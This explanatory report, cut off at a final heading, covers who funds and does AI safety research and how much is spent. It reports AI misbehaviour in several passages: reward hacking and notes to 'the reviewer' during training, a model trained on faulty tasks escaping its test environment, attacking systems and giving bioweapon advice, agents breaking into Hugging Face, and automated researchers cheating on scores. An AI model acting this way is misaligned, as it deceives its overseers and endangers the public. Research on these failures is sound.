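# Who funds and carries out AI safety research, and should its results be free to all?

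## What is AI safety research, who pays for it, and how much?

AI safety research aims to make AI systems reliable, controllable and resistant to misuse, or to measure how well they meet those goals. Four groups pay for it or carry it out: AI companies, universities, governments, and philanthropic foundations together with the non-profits they support. Traceable spending has risen from tens of millions of dollars a year in the early 2020s to more than a billion in 2026, and most of it comes from a small number of rich donors. Nobody outside the AI companies knows how much they spend on their own safety staff, but it may well be a large share of the total.

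### Safety research and capability research

Capability research aims to make AI systems able to do more, or to do it better or more cheaply. For example, researchers might train a model on more computer code so that it can finish longer programming jobs. An example of safety research is a project by the research group Apollo Research, one of the grantees in Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Apollo is building monitors that check an AI agent for signs of scheming without access to its inner workings. Scheming means pursuing hidden aims while seeming to cooperate.

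Much work is both safety research and product development. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers from a model and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the method to get a system to do what people want when nobody can write the goal down as a formula. It also turned raw text predictors into chatbots that customers would pay for, so a company could honestly record the cost as spending on either safety or product development.

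Computer security has the same problem. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), a call for proposals from an AI company, points out that the skills a model needs to find and patch software weaknesses also help an attacker exploit unpatched systems. People who add up safety spending differ on how to count work like this.

### Funders and performers

The organization that funds safety research is often not the one that carries it out. Frontier companies, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, usually do both, since they pay their own safety teams. Universities mostly carry out research rather than fund it. For example, one grant listed in Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* is from a foundation to the University of Texas at Austin for research on AI safety and computational complexity theory. Governments do some of each, partly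 through AI safety institutes, which test advanced models and do or fund safety research. Foundations almost exclusively fund research, and much of their money goes to non-profit laboratories that exist solely to do safety research.

Companies also sometimes fund outside researchers. The AI Safety Fund, which the industry backs through the Frontier Model Forum, gave more than $5 million to a cohort of 11 grantees, including Apollo and the California Institute of Technology.

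Philanthropists started this division of labour about a decade ago. Around 2015 Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $1 million to the Future of Life Institute, a Californian non-profit, to help reduce AI risk. In 2017 their foundation put $30 million into OpenAI's non-profit, and in 2021 Moskovitz joined a $124 million funding round for Anthropic, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. Both laboratories presented safety as their central concern, so a donor worried about AI could reasonably think that funding them would fund safety work.

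The laboratories then found investors, and within a few years OpenAI had raised more than $11 billion and Anthropic more than $7 billion. No foundation in the field could match these sums. The laboratories' in-house teams produced some of the field's best-known work. Anthropic's researchers did much to develop interpretability, the attempt to understand a model's internal computations. DeepMind's researchers studied how a system can learn a goal that looks right in training but turns out to be wrong in other situations.

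Governments began funding AI safety research in 2023. In April the United Kingdom announced £100 million for a taskforce that became its AI safety institute in November, the same month the United States announced its own. Late that year AI companies began to fund outside researchers on a noticeable scale, with $10 million from OpenAI for quick research grants and "$10 million+" for the AI Safety Fund.

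Meanwhile, philanthropists moved from funding new laboratories to paying for people who check on them. When a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers, in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research as one of two outside groups to analyse the breach. Redwood, a non-profit, had received $36 million in November 2025 from Coefficient Giving, the organisation through which Tuna and Moskovitz do most of their giving. In an interview in Smith's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026), Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, says that such infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". He has an obvious interest in saying so, but it is hard to name another funder that would have paid for Redwood at that size. Berger adds that the government institutes have had trouble keeping staff.

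### The totals, and how people arrive at them

The most careful tally of AI safety funding for 2024 comes to $111.2 million. Its compiler added up the AI safety grants in the main funds' databases and filled the gaps with announced programme budgets. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave more than half, $63.6 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn's money, gave $13.2 million. The US National Science Foundation and OpenAI's quick grants provided about $10 million each, and the rest came in amounts of $5 million or less.

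The compiler defined AI safety narrowly, as research to reduce the gravest risks from advanced AI, including human extinction. This excludes work on fairness, privacy, disinformation or lost jobs. The total also leaves out the British taskforce and what companies spend on their own researchers, which is by far the largest omission.

For the companies the same compiler tried a separate estimate in 2023:

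*annual spending = people on the safety team × average salary × 2*

The factor of two covers office space, benefits, computing and other overheads. It is a rule of thumb based on the tax returns of two non-profits, whose total spending was 1.6 and 3.3 times their wage bills. The formula gave a combined estimate of $32 million a year (range $19 million to $54 million) for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and a smaller firm called Conjecture. The compiler thought this too low even then, because companies use far more computing power than non-profits do, and it is certainly not a reliable estimate for 2026.

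The fullest source for more recent years is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of who gives what, which the donation platform Manifund last updated on 1 November 2026. It covers thirteen funders, with a note on each, and relies on grant lists where they exist and otherwise on job advertisements, private messages and guesswork. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from September 2026, adds the largest funder's own count. The table shows these figures alongside the 2024 tally. The bulletin's two totals for several funders are sums of its rows.

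| Year | Funder | Amount | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | All funders in the grant tally | $111.2 million | Grants and programmes on risks from advanced AI; no in-house company spending |
| 2024 | Coefficient Giving | $63.6 million | Its part of that tally |
| 2024 | Coefficient Giving | $168 million | Coefficient Giving's own count of commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing people and organisations into the field) |
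| 2025 | Coefficient Giving | $351 million | The same basis |
| 2025 | Coefficient Giving | $409 million | Manifund's count of all grants on two public fund lists |
| 2025 | Eight funders, Coefficient included | About $566 million | Sum of the bulletin's rows for 2025; some money appears twice |
| 2026, expected | Coefficient Giving | Over $1 billion | Commitments, on its own basis |
| 2026, expected | OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | Estimate; the foundation has published no list of these grants |
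| 2026, expected | Longview Philanthropy | $200 million | A target from hiring material that Longview has since taken down |
| 2026, expected | Macroscopic | Up to $100 million | Planned giving across all its focus areas |
| 2026, expected | Astralis Foundation | About $100 million | Money it plans to mobilise by the end of the year |
| 2026, expected | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $64 million | Its main grant round, mostly on AI |
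| 2026, expected | Seven smaller funders | $138 million | Mostly estimates and projections |
| 2026, expected | All thirteen | About $1.85 billion | Sum of the bulletin's rows for 2026; some money appears twice |
| From 2026, over five years | Nvidia | "Valued at $250 million" | Computing power for British research; outside the sum above |

In Coefficient's own series, spending grew roughly sixfold in two years, from $168 million to $351 million and then to more than $1 billion. This series is a better guide to the trend than the totals of $111 million and $1.85 billion, because one organisation made all three counts on what seems to be one basis. The two totals, also two years apart, cover different funders and use different definitions, so comparing them cannot establish that spending grew almost seventeenfold.

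That is still small compared with the money going into making AI more capable, which Tuna described to Forbes India as "hundreds of billions of dollars". If that means only $200 billion, the whole $1.85 billion is less than one per cent of it.

### The Resolution grant

The largest single item in the 2026 funding is a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving to Resolution, a new non-profit led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. The grant, announced in July 2026, is Coefficient Giving's biggest ever for AI safety and exceeds the whole tally for 2024. Resolution works on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its designers intend. It wants results closer to proofs than to test scores, and plans to have mathematicians and AI systems work on the theory together.

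Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes the grant as a "base" of $108 million plus $52 million that depends on "a combination of hiring success and compute needs". About a third of the total may therefore arrive late or never. Resolution will pass on a small part of the base as grants to other groups. The rest pays for researchers and computing, which includes AI models to help with the reasoning and processors for small and medium-sized experiments, but not large training runs. Salaries will be well above the norm for universities and charities, though Resolution acknowledges that it cannot match the shares that frontier companies give their staff.

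Six weeks passed between the first conversation and the confirmed grant. Coefficient is currently Resolution's only funder, and Resolution says it will look for others once it has results to show.

### Why no reliable total exists

The biggest gap in the funding data is spending by AI companies, which do not publish their safety budgets. Outsiders have to rely on visible signs such as staffing and publications. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson made a rough estimate from staffing and concluded that investment in safety roles appears negligible compared with spending on more powerful systems. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* counts publications instead, but cautions at the start that the link between papers and real effort is doubtful. That caution is justified, because a company can publish a lot of cheap safety work or keep expensive safety work private,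 and neither staff lists nor lists of papers show which researchers got the processors.

University spending is nearly as hard to estimate. The 2024 tally puts universities' own contribution, excluding what the big AI safety donors give them, at about $1 million a year, with a range from $220,000 to $64 million.

Foundation spending is also hard to measure, even though many foundations publish every grant. The table has two figures for Coefficient Giving in 2024, $63.6 million and Coefficient's own figure of $168 million. Using the larger one raises the year's total from $111 million to about $216 million. Part of the difference must come from the larger figure's wider definition, which includes security work and fieldbuilding. Part may come from grants missing from the public database. Manifund found that neither the Resolution grant nor a Redwood grant of more than $70 million appears there.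 It also found that the 2025 total for one of Coefficient's funds fell from $97 million to $85 million within two weeks, apparently because staff had re-dated or reclassified grants.

Annual totals also depend on when grants are counted. Coefficient reports commitments, and in August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, a little more than in all of 2025. But the Redwood money covers two years, and a $68 million grant to Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI, covers three. If Coefficient books such grants in the year it approves them, as the word "committed" suggests, the billion for 2026 will pay for research well into 2028 or 2029. The OpenAI Foundation's target is even looser. It planned to invest more than $1 billion across all its programmes within a year, and by late September it had approved over $750 million in grant agreements and paid out nearly $200 million.

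Some money also appears twice. Coefficient funds BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that makes small grants of its own, and both have a row in the bulletin. Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million of a $20 million programme at the US National Science Foundation. Two of the smaller funders also contribute to the Alignment Project, a pooled research fund that the British institute runs with help from AI companies. Manifund judges that the repeats in its table do not change the broad picture, which is probably true as long as one row is so much larger than the others.

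Some funders give computing power instead of money. Thinking Machines Lab gives its safety grants, of up to $50,000 each, as credits for its own model-training service. Nvidia's $250 million gift is also computing power, at a value that Nvidia presumably set. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife, Lori, donate computing capacity to scientists and universities as well, according to Observer's *How A.I.'s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026). A credit is worth its list price to a researcher who would otherwise have bought the service, but it costs the company only what it spends to run machines it already owns, which could be much less. Manifund leaves Nvidia out of its table. If the gift were spread evenly over five years, Nvidia would have ranked seventh for 2026, at $50 million.

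The most ambitious attempt to collect this information in one place is Trace, a public database that Manifund opened in August 2026. *Announcing Trace* gave its coverage as $2.8 billion of AI safety funding, over 4,500 grants and over 700 funders. By November, the funding covered had reached $3.5 billion. Manifund warns that AI software assigned most of the labels that sort grants by cause, and that the totals for funders who report nothing are best guesses. For the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, Trace lists an estimate of $25 million in 2026, while Manifund's own bulletin expects $40 million, based on private communications. This $15 million gap suggests that Trace's smaller entries are only rough estimates.

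Philanthropic commitments to AI safety for 2026 are between one and two billion dollars, though only the order of magnitude is reliable. Any figure for total spending, including spending by companies, is a guess.

### A field with few donors

Although the numbers are weak, they show that the giving is highly concentrated. Coefficient accounts for about 72 per cent of the 2025 money in Manifund's table and 54 per cent of what the table projects for 2026. Two people, Tuna and Moskovitz, supplied most of the $7 billion Coefficient has given to all causes since it began. It now serves other donors too, but they accounted for only about a fifth of its giving in 2025, or over $200 million out of a little more than $1 billion. The $200 million figure comes from Tuna and was published by Stanford PACS, a university centre on philanthropy.

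The fall from 72 to 54 per cent only partly reflects a broader base of donors, because several names in the table draw on the same two fortunes, those of Moskovitz and Tallinn. Some of the money does come from other donors. The Astralis Foundation pools money from more than a dozen donors, and the German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years in September 2026. But the Survival and Flourishing Fund's giving almost doubled, from $35 million to $64 million, when Moskovitz became its second donor in 2026. He is paying $29.03 million of the main round and Tallinn $34.10 million, which is almost exactly what the fund recommended in 2025 without Moskovitz. Both men are also among the first backers of Lightcone Commons, a new platform on which several donors share one panel of evaluators.

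FAR.AI, a non-profit laboratory, emphasizes its range of supporters in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). The main ones include Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences, all of which appear in Manifund's table. Foundations with broader purposes have mostly played a minor role. Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records two grants to that institute for meetings of leading scientists on AI risk. Together they are worth $450,000, and the Resolution grant is more than 350 times as large.

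Because AI safety research has few donors, few people judge which projects get funded. A handful of large funds give out most of the money privately, as *Find funding fast* notes, and their staff are short of time. Coefficient says its impact is limited mainly by staff time, not money. It has sped up by cutting steps, so a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its investigator. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, thezvi (2025), an evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, describes the same shortage of time. In 2021 thezvi struggled to find applications worth supporting, but by 2025 there were more good ones than the fund could pay for and no time to investigate each seriously. Quick decisions by people who know the field are probably better than slow ones when the field moves this fast. But relying on them also means that the field neglects whatever two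 or three organisations overlook.

AI safety research lost a major donor in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt and the FTX Future Fund, which gave away money from the exchange, closed. The fund had opened that February and had given about $32 million to AI safety projects by August, more than two-thirds of what Open Philanthropy would spend on the subject in all of 2023. Many groups whose grants dated from after 11 August had to return the money as part of the bankruptcy, which is hard for a non-profit that has already used its grant to hire people.

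The Long-Term Future Fund closed more quietly, in August 2026. For years it had made 100 to 200 small grants annually, typically to individuals and new projects, worth $5 million to $6 million in total. Its database lists 20 grants for 2025, worth $1.2 million. Its managers said it closed partly because of institutional friction over grants to individuals, for-profit companies and work close to policy. People at the start of their careers had a lean year or more before other funders filled the gap. By November 2026 BlueDot had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million, nearly all of them that year, and the old fund's successor was raising money. The new funding is less independent, though. Direct donations from the public supplied about half of the old fund's money in 2022, whereas BlueDot's backers include Coefficient, with a grant of $25.6 million over three years.

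Losing Coefficient would cut the projection for 2026 from $1.85 billion to about $850 million. Of that remainder, $250 million would come from the OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth is largely a stake in OpenAI. Without the foundation's money too, about $600 million would be left, some of it from donors who also give through Coefficient. No other funder in the table could take over grants the size of Resolution's or Redwood's without dropping most of what it now supports.

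Tuna and Moskovitz have said they want to give away the vast majority of their fortune as quickly as they can, and nothing suggests that they mean to stop. The likelier danger is that several donors become poorer at the same time, because their money has the same source. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of frontier AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". All seven of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, which Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* put at $37.8 billion in total when investors valued the company at $380 billion. (Transformer discloses that its own primary funder is Coefficient Giving, so the reporting on this money also depends partly on it.) Berger told Smith that stock-market listings by Anthropic and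 OpenAI could add some $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. That estimate comes from a model which assumes that donors gain about $370 billion of new charitable assets and spend a tenth of them each year, across all causes. AI safety might get only a small share of that, but it would still exceed everything in the table.

Some funders have tried to reduce their financial ties to AI companies. Tuna and Moskovitz moved their stake in Anthropic, worth an estimated $500 million in late 2025, into a non-profit vehicle, partly to dispel any appearance of a conflict of interest. When Coefficient invests in AI companies, by default it now donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. Astralis refuses money from the major AI companies and their employees. These measures address the suspicion that a funder might be lenient towards a company it partly owns, but only the Astralis rule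 does much to reduce the risk that funding shrinks when AI shares fall.

Anthropic had gone public by late November 2026, when Austin Chen, the founder of Manifund, asked in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) how likely the frontier companies were to lose about 80 per cent of their value within two years. He suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are also heavily exposed to AI. One person he consulted passed on an AI model's estimate of 10 per cent but would have guessed higher. Another wondered whether a crash would matter, since safety money might be worth much less if AI had stalled. This view has some merit, because a crash would probably slow the research that creates new dangers. But the models already in use would stay in use, and their makers would be cutting costs while the outside groups that check on them were losing their donors.

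## What do AI companies contribute, and what do they leave undone?

Frontier companies do some safety research that nobody else can, because it requires their unreleased models, their training data and tasks, their records of how customers use their products, or very large amounts of computing power. Their papers are also the most cited in the field. Most of these papers are about making a model behave well and testing it before release, and far fewer are about what happens once millions of people use it. The companies have a mixed record of keeping their promises of staff and computing power for safety research, and outsiders can check few of those promises.

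### Work that only a developer can do

Some safety problems are easiest to fix while a model is still in training. In February 2026, Anthropic's staff noticed that Mythos Preview, a model they were training, had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even when nobody had mentioned one. It had also learned to earn a reward meant for honesty by piling up disclaimers, an example of reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task. The staff discarded three days of training, returned to a copy saved before the habit formed, and changed the training tasks, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Someone who first gets access to the model after its release can report such a habit but cannot undo the training that caused it.

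The training tasks are just as hard for outsiders to reach. Models now learn a lot from practice tasks that software scores, and a flawed task can reward cheating. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing these tasks faster than it could vet them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month, during which staff flagged faults in more than 10 per cent of the tasks in use.

Anthropic then trained a large model on 80 of the bad tasks, all real ones that earlier models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other computer systems, and gave advice on making bioweapons when that would satisfy a grader. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. Academics could train a model to cheat on tasks they had made up, but only a developer can test what its own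 faulty tasks do to its own models, so nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment. Anthropic also credits its clean-up of the tasks with keeping its released models from behaving worse. That is plausible, but training a model on 80 bad tasks on purpose is weak evidence of what a few overlooked ones would do.

Other questions require usage records, such as how often people use a model for fraud, or whether long conversations make lonely users lonelier. Companies have the conversation logs and incident reports. Anthropic has used such records to document recruitment fraud, malware development and networks of fake political accounts, all carried out with the help of its Claude models. Outsiders mostly learn of such cases after the press reports them.

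Compute matters most for research on the largest models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates safety's share of the company's compute. Safety work took about 6 per cent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The figure covers one week at one company, which decided for itself what counted as safety, and it cannot be converted into dollars without the total. It still gives outsiders more information than they had before. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers, so any extra compute for safety has to come from one of the other two. A company under commercial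 pressure will not find it easy to cut either.

### What the companies publish

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of company and university research. It started with 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). A keyword search picked out papers that might concern safety and reliability. An OpenAI model then read their titles and abstracts and discarded most of the papers, leaving 1,178.

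Of these, 383 came from companies and 795 from universities. The paper's main table also lists 2,157 company papers and 6,104 university papers under the label "All Generative AI". But the four numbers add up to exactly 9,439, so the second pair must exclude the safety papers. Safety therefore made up about 15 per cent of the companies' papers (383 of 2,540), slightly more than the 11.5 per cent for universities (795 of 6,899). These percentages don't measure how much money or effort went into safety.

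The gap in influence is far wider. Strauss and colleagues credited each institution with its share of a paper's authors, so OpenAI gets half a paper if two of the four authors work there. Counted this way, the companies' generative AI papers averaged 78 citations each and the universities' averaged 22. In safety research alone, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities. The true gap may be larger, because the data omit about 13,000 citations of a well-known OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions. Citations measure attention, and a paper about a famous product gets plenty of it whatever its quality. But attention also shapes a field's research, because other researchers build on the methods and problems they read about.

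The companies' safety research is mostly about alignment and about testing and evaluation. Most of the testing concerns models before release. A rough check the researchers ran with two AI models suggested that only 15 to 35 per cent of the testing papers dealt substantively with models in use, with little difference between companies and universities. Universities now do most of the research on ethics and bias, such as whether a model rates job applicants differently by race.

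Strauss and colleagues also searched the titles and abstracts of all the generative AI papers, not only those on safety, for words connected with high-stakes uses and harms. About 4 per cent of the companies' papers matched, and 6 per cent of the universities'. The counts below are adjusted for authorship.

| Subject | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
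| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| Accuracy, including made-up facts and coding errors | 28 | 24 |
| Persuasion, flattery, addiction and reward hacking | 16 | 6 |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 16 | 5 |
| Disclosure, auditing and standards | 15 | 7 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 |

Universities published about 2.3 papers on generative AI for every company paper, but on misinformation the ratio was more than six to one. Accuracy is the one large subject where companies nearly keep up with universities, and inaccuracy is the fault paying customers are most likely to notice. None of the papers on behaviour dealt with addiction or with users who form relationships with a chatbot, although Character.AI, which makes chatbot companions, was already facing lawsuits over teenagers who had formed such relationships.

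The researchers conclude that companies "severely neglect" the risks of deployed AI. By their measure, universities neglect them nearly as badly, at 6 per cent compared with 4 per cent for companies. The keyword search is also imprecise. It counts any paper with "finance" in its abstract, though only 18 per cent of the finance papers were about safety, and it misses a paper on addictive chatbots if the abstract uses other words.

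The sample leaves out Chinese companies, xAI, and non-profit laboratories such as Redwood. The researchers included blog posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites but did not search Meta's site by hand. The sample ends in March 2025, well before the AI agents of 2026 began breaking into other people's computers.

Most importantly, the count covers only what companies make public. Google DeepMind published far fewer papers in 2024 than in 2023, possibly to keep its findings from competitors. A company may also monitor its products for misuse every day and never write a paper about it. So the 4 per cent is better evidence that the public can learn little from companies about AI in use than that the companies themselves know little. That is still a serious gap, because a hospital or a regulator cannot act on findings that stay inside the company.

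### What companies gain from safety research

An older study, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), helps to explain this pattern. It sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 into 11 categories. It covered only technical work on building AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale harm, so it cannot confirm or refute the gap in research on deployed products. Thirty-one papers were about better ways to train models on human feedback, 19 about interpretability, ten about robustness (good behaviour on strange inputs) and nine about tests for dangerous capabilities. Five other categories shared the remaining 11 papers. There were no papers in the last two categories, the safety of several AI systems acting together and ways to contain a model that may be working against its developer.

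Because companies leave some research unpublished, Delaney and colleagues also asked what a company would gain from each kind. They considered three incentives:

- **Reputation.** A company with a good name for safety finds it easier to attract staff and customers, and it has more to lose from an accident.
- **Regulation.** Some research helps a company comply with laws. A rule that AI decisions must be explainable, for example, gives it a reason to pay for interpretability.
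- **Usefulness.** Some research makes the product better, as training on human feedback did for chatbots.

Human feedback, the largest category, scores well on usefulness and also on reputation, because it makes chatbots less offensive. The researchers deliberately left the values of the people in charge out of their analysis. Reducing AI risk was an important motive for all three companies when they began, but the researchers could not tell how that would affect the choice of projects, and they expected profit to matter more as the sums involved grew.

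They named three areas that companies had little reason to take up and that would probably progress slowly without outside funding. Two years later, the forecast looks about half right. One area was "safety by design", which includes formal proofs that a system will behave in a certain way. It has since found outside funding, as Resolution's grant from Coefficient Giving is for roughly this kind of work. Another was the safety of several AI systems acting together. Strauss and colleagues also found very little company research on AI agents, the kind of system behind the Hugging Face breach.

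The forecast was less accurate about the third area, building small examples of misbehaving AI to study. Anthropic's model trained on 80 faulty tasks is such an example, though a large one. The incentives had changed, because a month before publishing that work, Anthropic had admitted that its own models had got into other organisations' computers. Such incentives change quickly, so a funder who uses them to decide what to leave to the companies should check them again every year or so.

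The regulatory incentive has since weakened in the United States. The Trump administration cancelled requirements for developers to share safety test results with the government, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026). In September 2026 six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside assessments. Its commitments seem to go little further than what companies had already promised, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*.

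That leaves reputation and usefulness as the companies' main incentives, and these can lead them in the wrong direction. Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists competition, profit and planned share offerings among the obstacles to a slowdown that the companies' leaders say they want, though OpenAI did postpone its offering while it continued its safety work. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, who campaigns against monopolies, thinks many of the companies' worries are sincere. But he points out in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that these companies are also vulnerable to cheaper rivals, which strict safety rules might hold back.

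Companies have little incentive to research harm from ordinary use. Such research seldom improves the product, no American rule requires it, and a published finding can damage the company's reputation or be used in a lawsuit. Companies therefore probably do little of it in public. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists four areas: security, safeguards, alignment and policy. "Safeguards" there means preventing dangerous use of its models, which would cover use by a fraudster but perhaps not by a teenager who talks to a chatbot all night.

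### Automated safety researchers

Companies may soon be able to turn compute directly into research labour. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study from August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set AI agents to work on ten known faults in language models, including deception, flattery and invented facts. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) examined whether AI could help safety research keep up with AI that improves ever faster.

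For each fault, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked side by side for up to 48 hours. Each copy read a survey of earlier research, chose a method, and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then trained a small, freely available model for about half an hour on a single high-end processor. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five public tests, and the copies shared their results. The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

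*gap closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)*

The researchers combined the test scores with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero if it failed to improve on even one test. They also rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. A monitor blocked any method that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model.

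The leading method for each of the ten faults also improved the score on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually because an agent had resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

Twenty-eight safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one of seven faults, and on all seven the best automated method beat the best human one. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to do this. On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap, while six researchers' methods averaged 20 per cent. But this compares the agents' best method with the average human one. The best human proposal came much closer, and Anthropic reports that the agents' method performed 20 per cent better than that proposal.

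The people also had only one try and never saw a result, whereas the agents could learn from about 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that taking the best of so many noisy scores biases the agents' result upwards, and they do not treat this as a direct comparison. They read it as evidence for a division of labour in which agents find promising methods and people refine them. The experiment supports that conclusion but little more. A fair comparison would let the human researchers run their experiments too.

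It is not clear that this work favours the companies, and the main experiment might narrow the gap between them and outside researchers. An agent costs roughly $4 an hour to run, so running five for 48 hours costs about $960, plus the cost of the processors. Many university groups could afford that, and Anthropic has released the code for anyone to use.

A smaller test at the end of the paper supports the opposite conclusion. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, the agent found a method that closed 65 per cent of the safety gap with only about 2,400 training examples. Anthropic's full process closed 72 per cent in the released Opus 4.8. The test covered only the same ten faults, and the agent was optimising for the same audit that produced its score, so the result does not show that 2,400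 examples can replace a company's alignment training. But only Anthropic could have run the test. If automated research keeps improving, a company will be able to put hundreds of agents to work on each new model before anyone outside the company has seen it.

Outsiders would then have trouble checking the results. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that automated safety research could look convincing and still contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. (Geoffrey Irving, who now leads Resolution, co-wrote it.) The paper's main concern is work where nobody can easily say what a right answer looks like. Chen and colleagues avoided that problem by choosing faults with public tests, so their success is only weak evidence about work that lacks such tests. For that work, a second group with access to the same model might be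 the best protection available, and at present the company decides whether any second group gets access.

### Promises of compute and staff

OpenAI had announced a similar ambition three years earlier in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). The company aimed to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and to solve the alignment of superhuman AI within four years. It promised the effort 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then and said it would share the results broadly.

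Less than a year later OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 people. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work who said it never received anything close to the promised amount. Managers repeatedly turned down its requests for more processors. All six spoke anonymously, some for fear of losing their jobs or their shares in the company, and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. But Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, said publicly after he resigned that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Together, these accounts are good evidence that OpenAI was not keeping its promise when it closed the team.

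The promise was also so vague that a breach would have been hard to prove. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether it meant 20 per cent each year, 5 per cent a year for four years, or very little until the last year. OpenAI had written that it expected "many teams" to contribute, so it could have counted work done elsewhere in the company towards the pledge. The 20 per cent applied to the compute OpenAI had in July 2023. If its compute grew tenfold over the four years, the pledge would equal 2 per cent of what it had at the end.

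Some of the people who wanted to do this work went elsewhere to do it. In August, Fortune (2024) listed Jan Hendrik Kirchner among the staff who had left OpenAI. He and two others wrote the study of automated researchers at Anthropic.

Anthropic's best-documented commitment of staff looks better, partly because Anthropic reported it after the fact. Starting in April 2026, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also moved temporarily from model training to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. A company gives something up when it delays new products, and Anthropic started before the summer's incidents had embarrassed it.

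Still, the move was temporary and mainly about security. Better security protects the public from stolen models, but it also protects the company's most valuable property and its customers' data, which Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to do. During the effort, Anthropic also overlooked the tests that outside partners run on unreleased models. In July it disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems during such tests, in an environment that someone had mistakenly left connected to the internet. Anthropic itself also supplied the figure of 150 and judged that the teams had met their criteria.

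To check promises like these, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that each company log all its computing jobs, and the purpose of each, in a database open to auditors. Even then, they expect companies to look for loopholes, such as labeling capability research as something else.

Staff who report a broken promise also take a risk. In October 2026 three researchers said that OpenAI had fired them, and wrote that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work". That is their account. Separately, David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety team, told the Los Angeles Times that letting companies police themselves was "no substitute for hard law".

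### The case for keeping safety teams close

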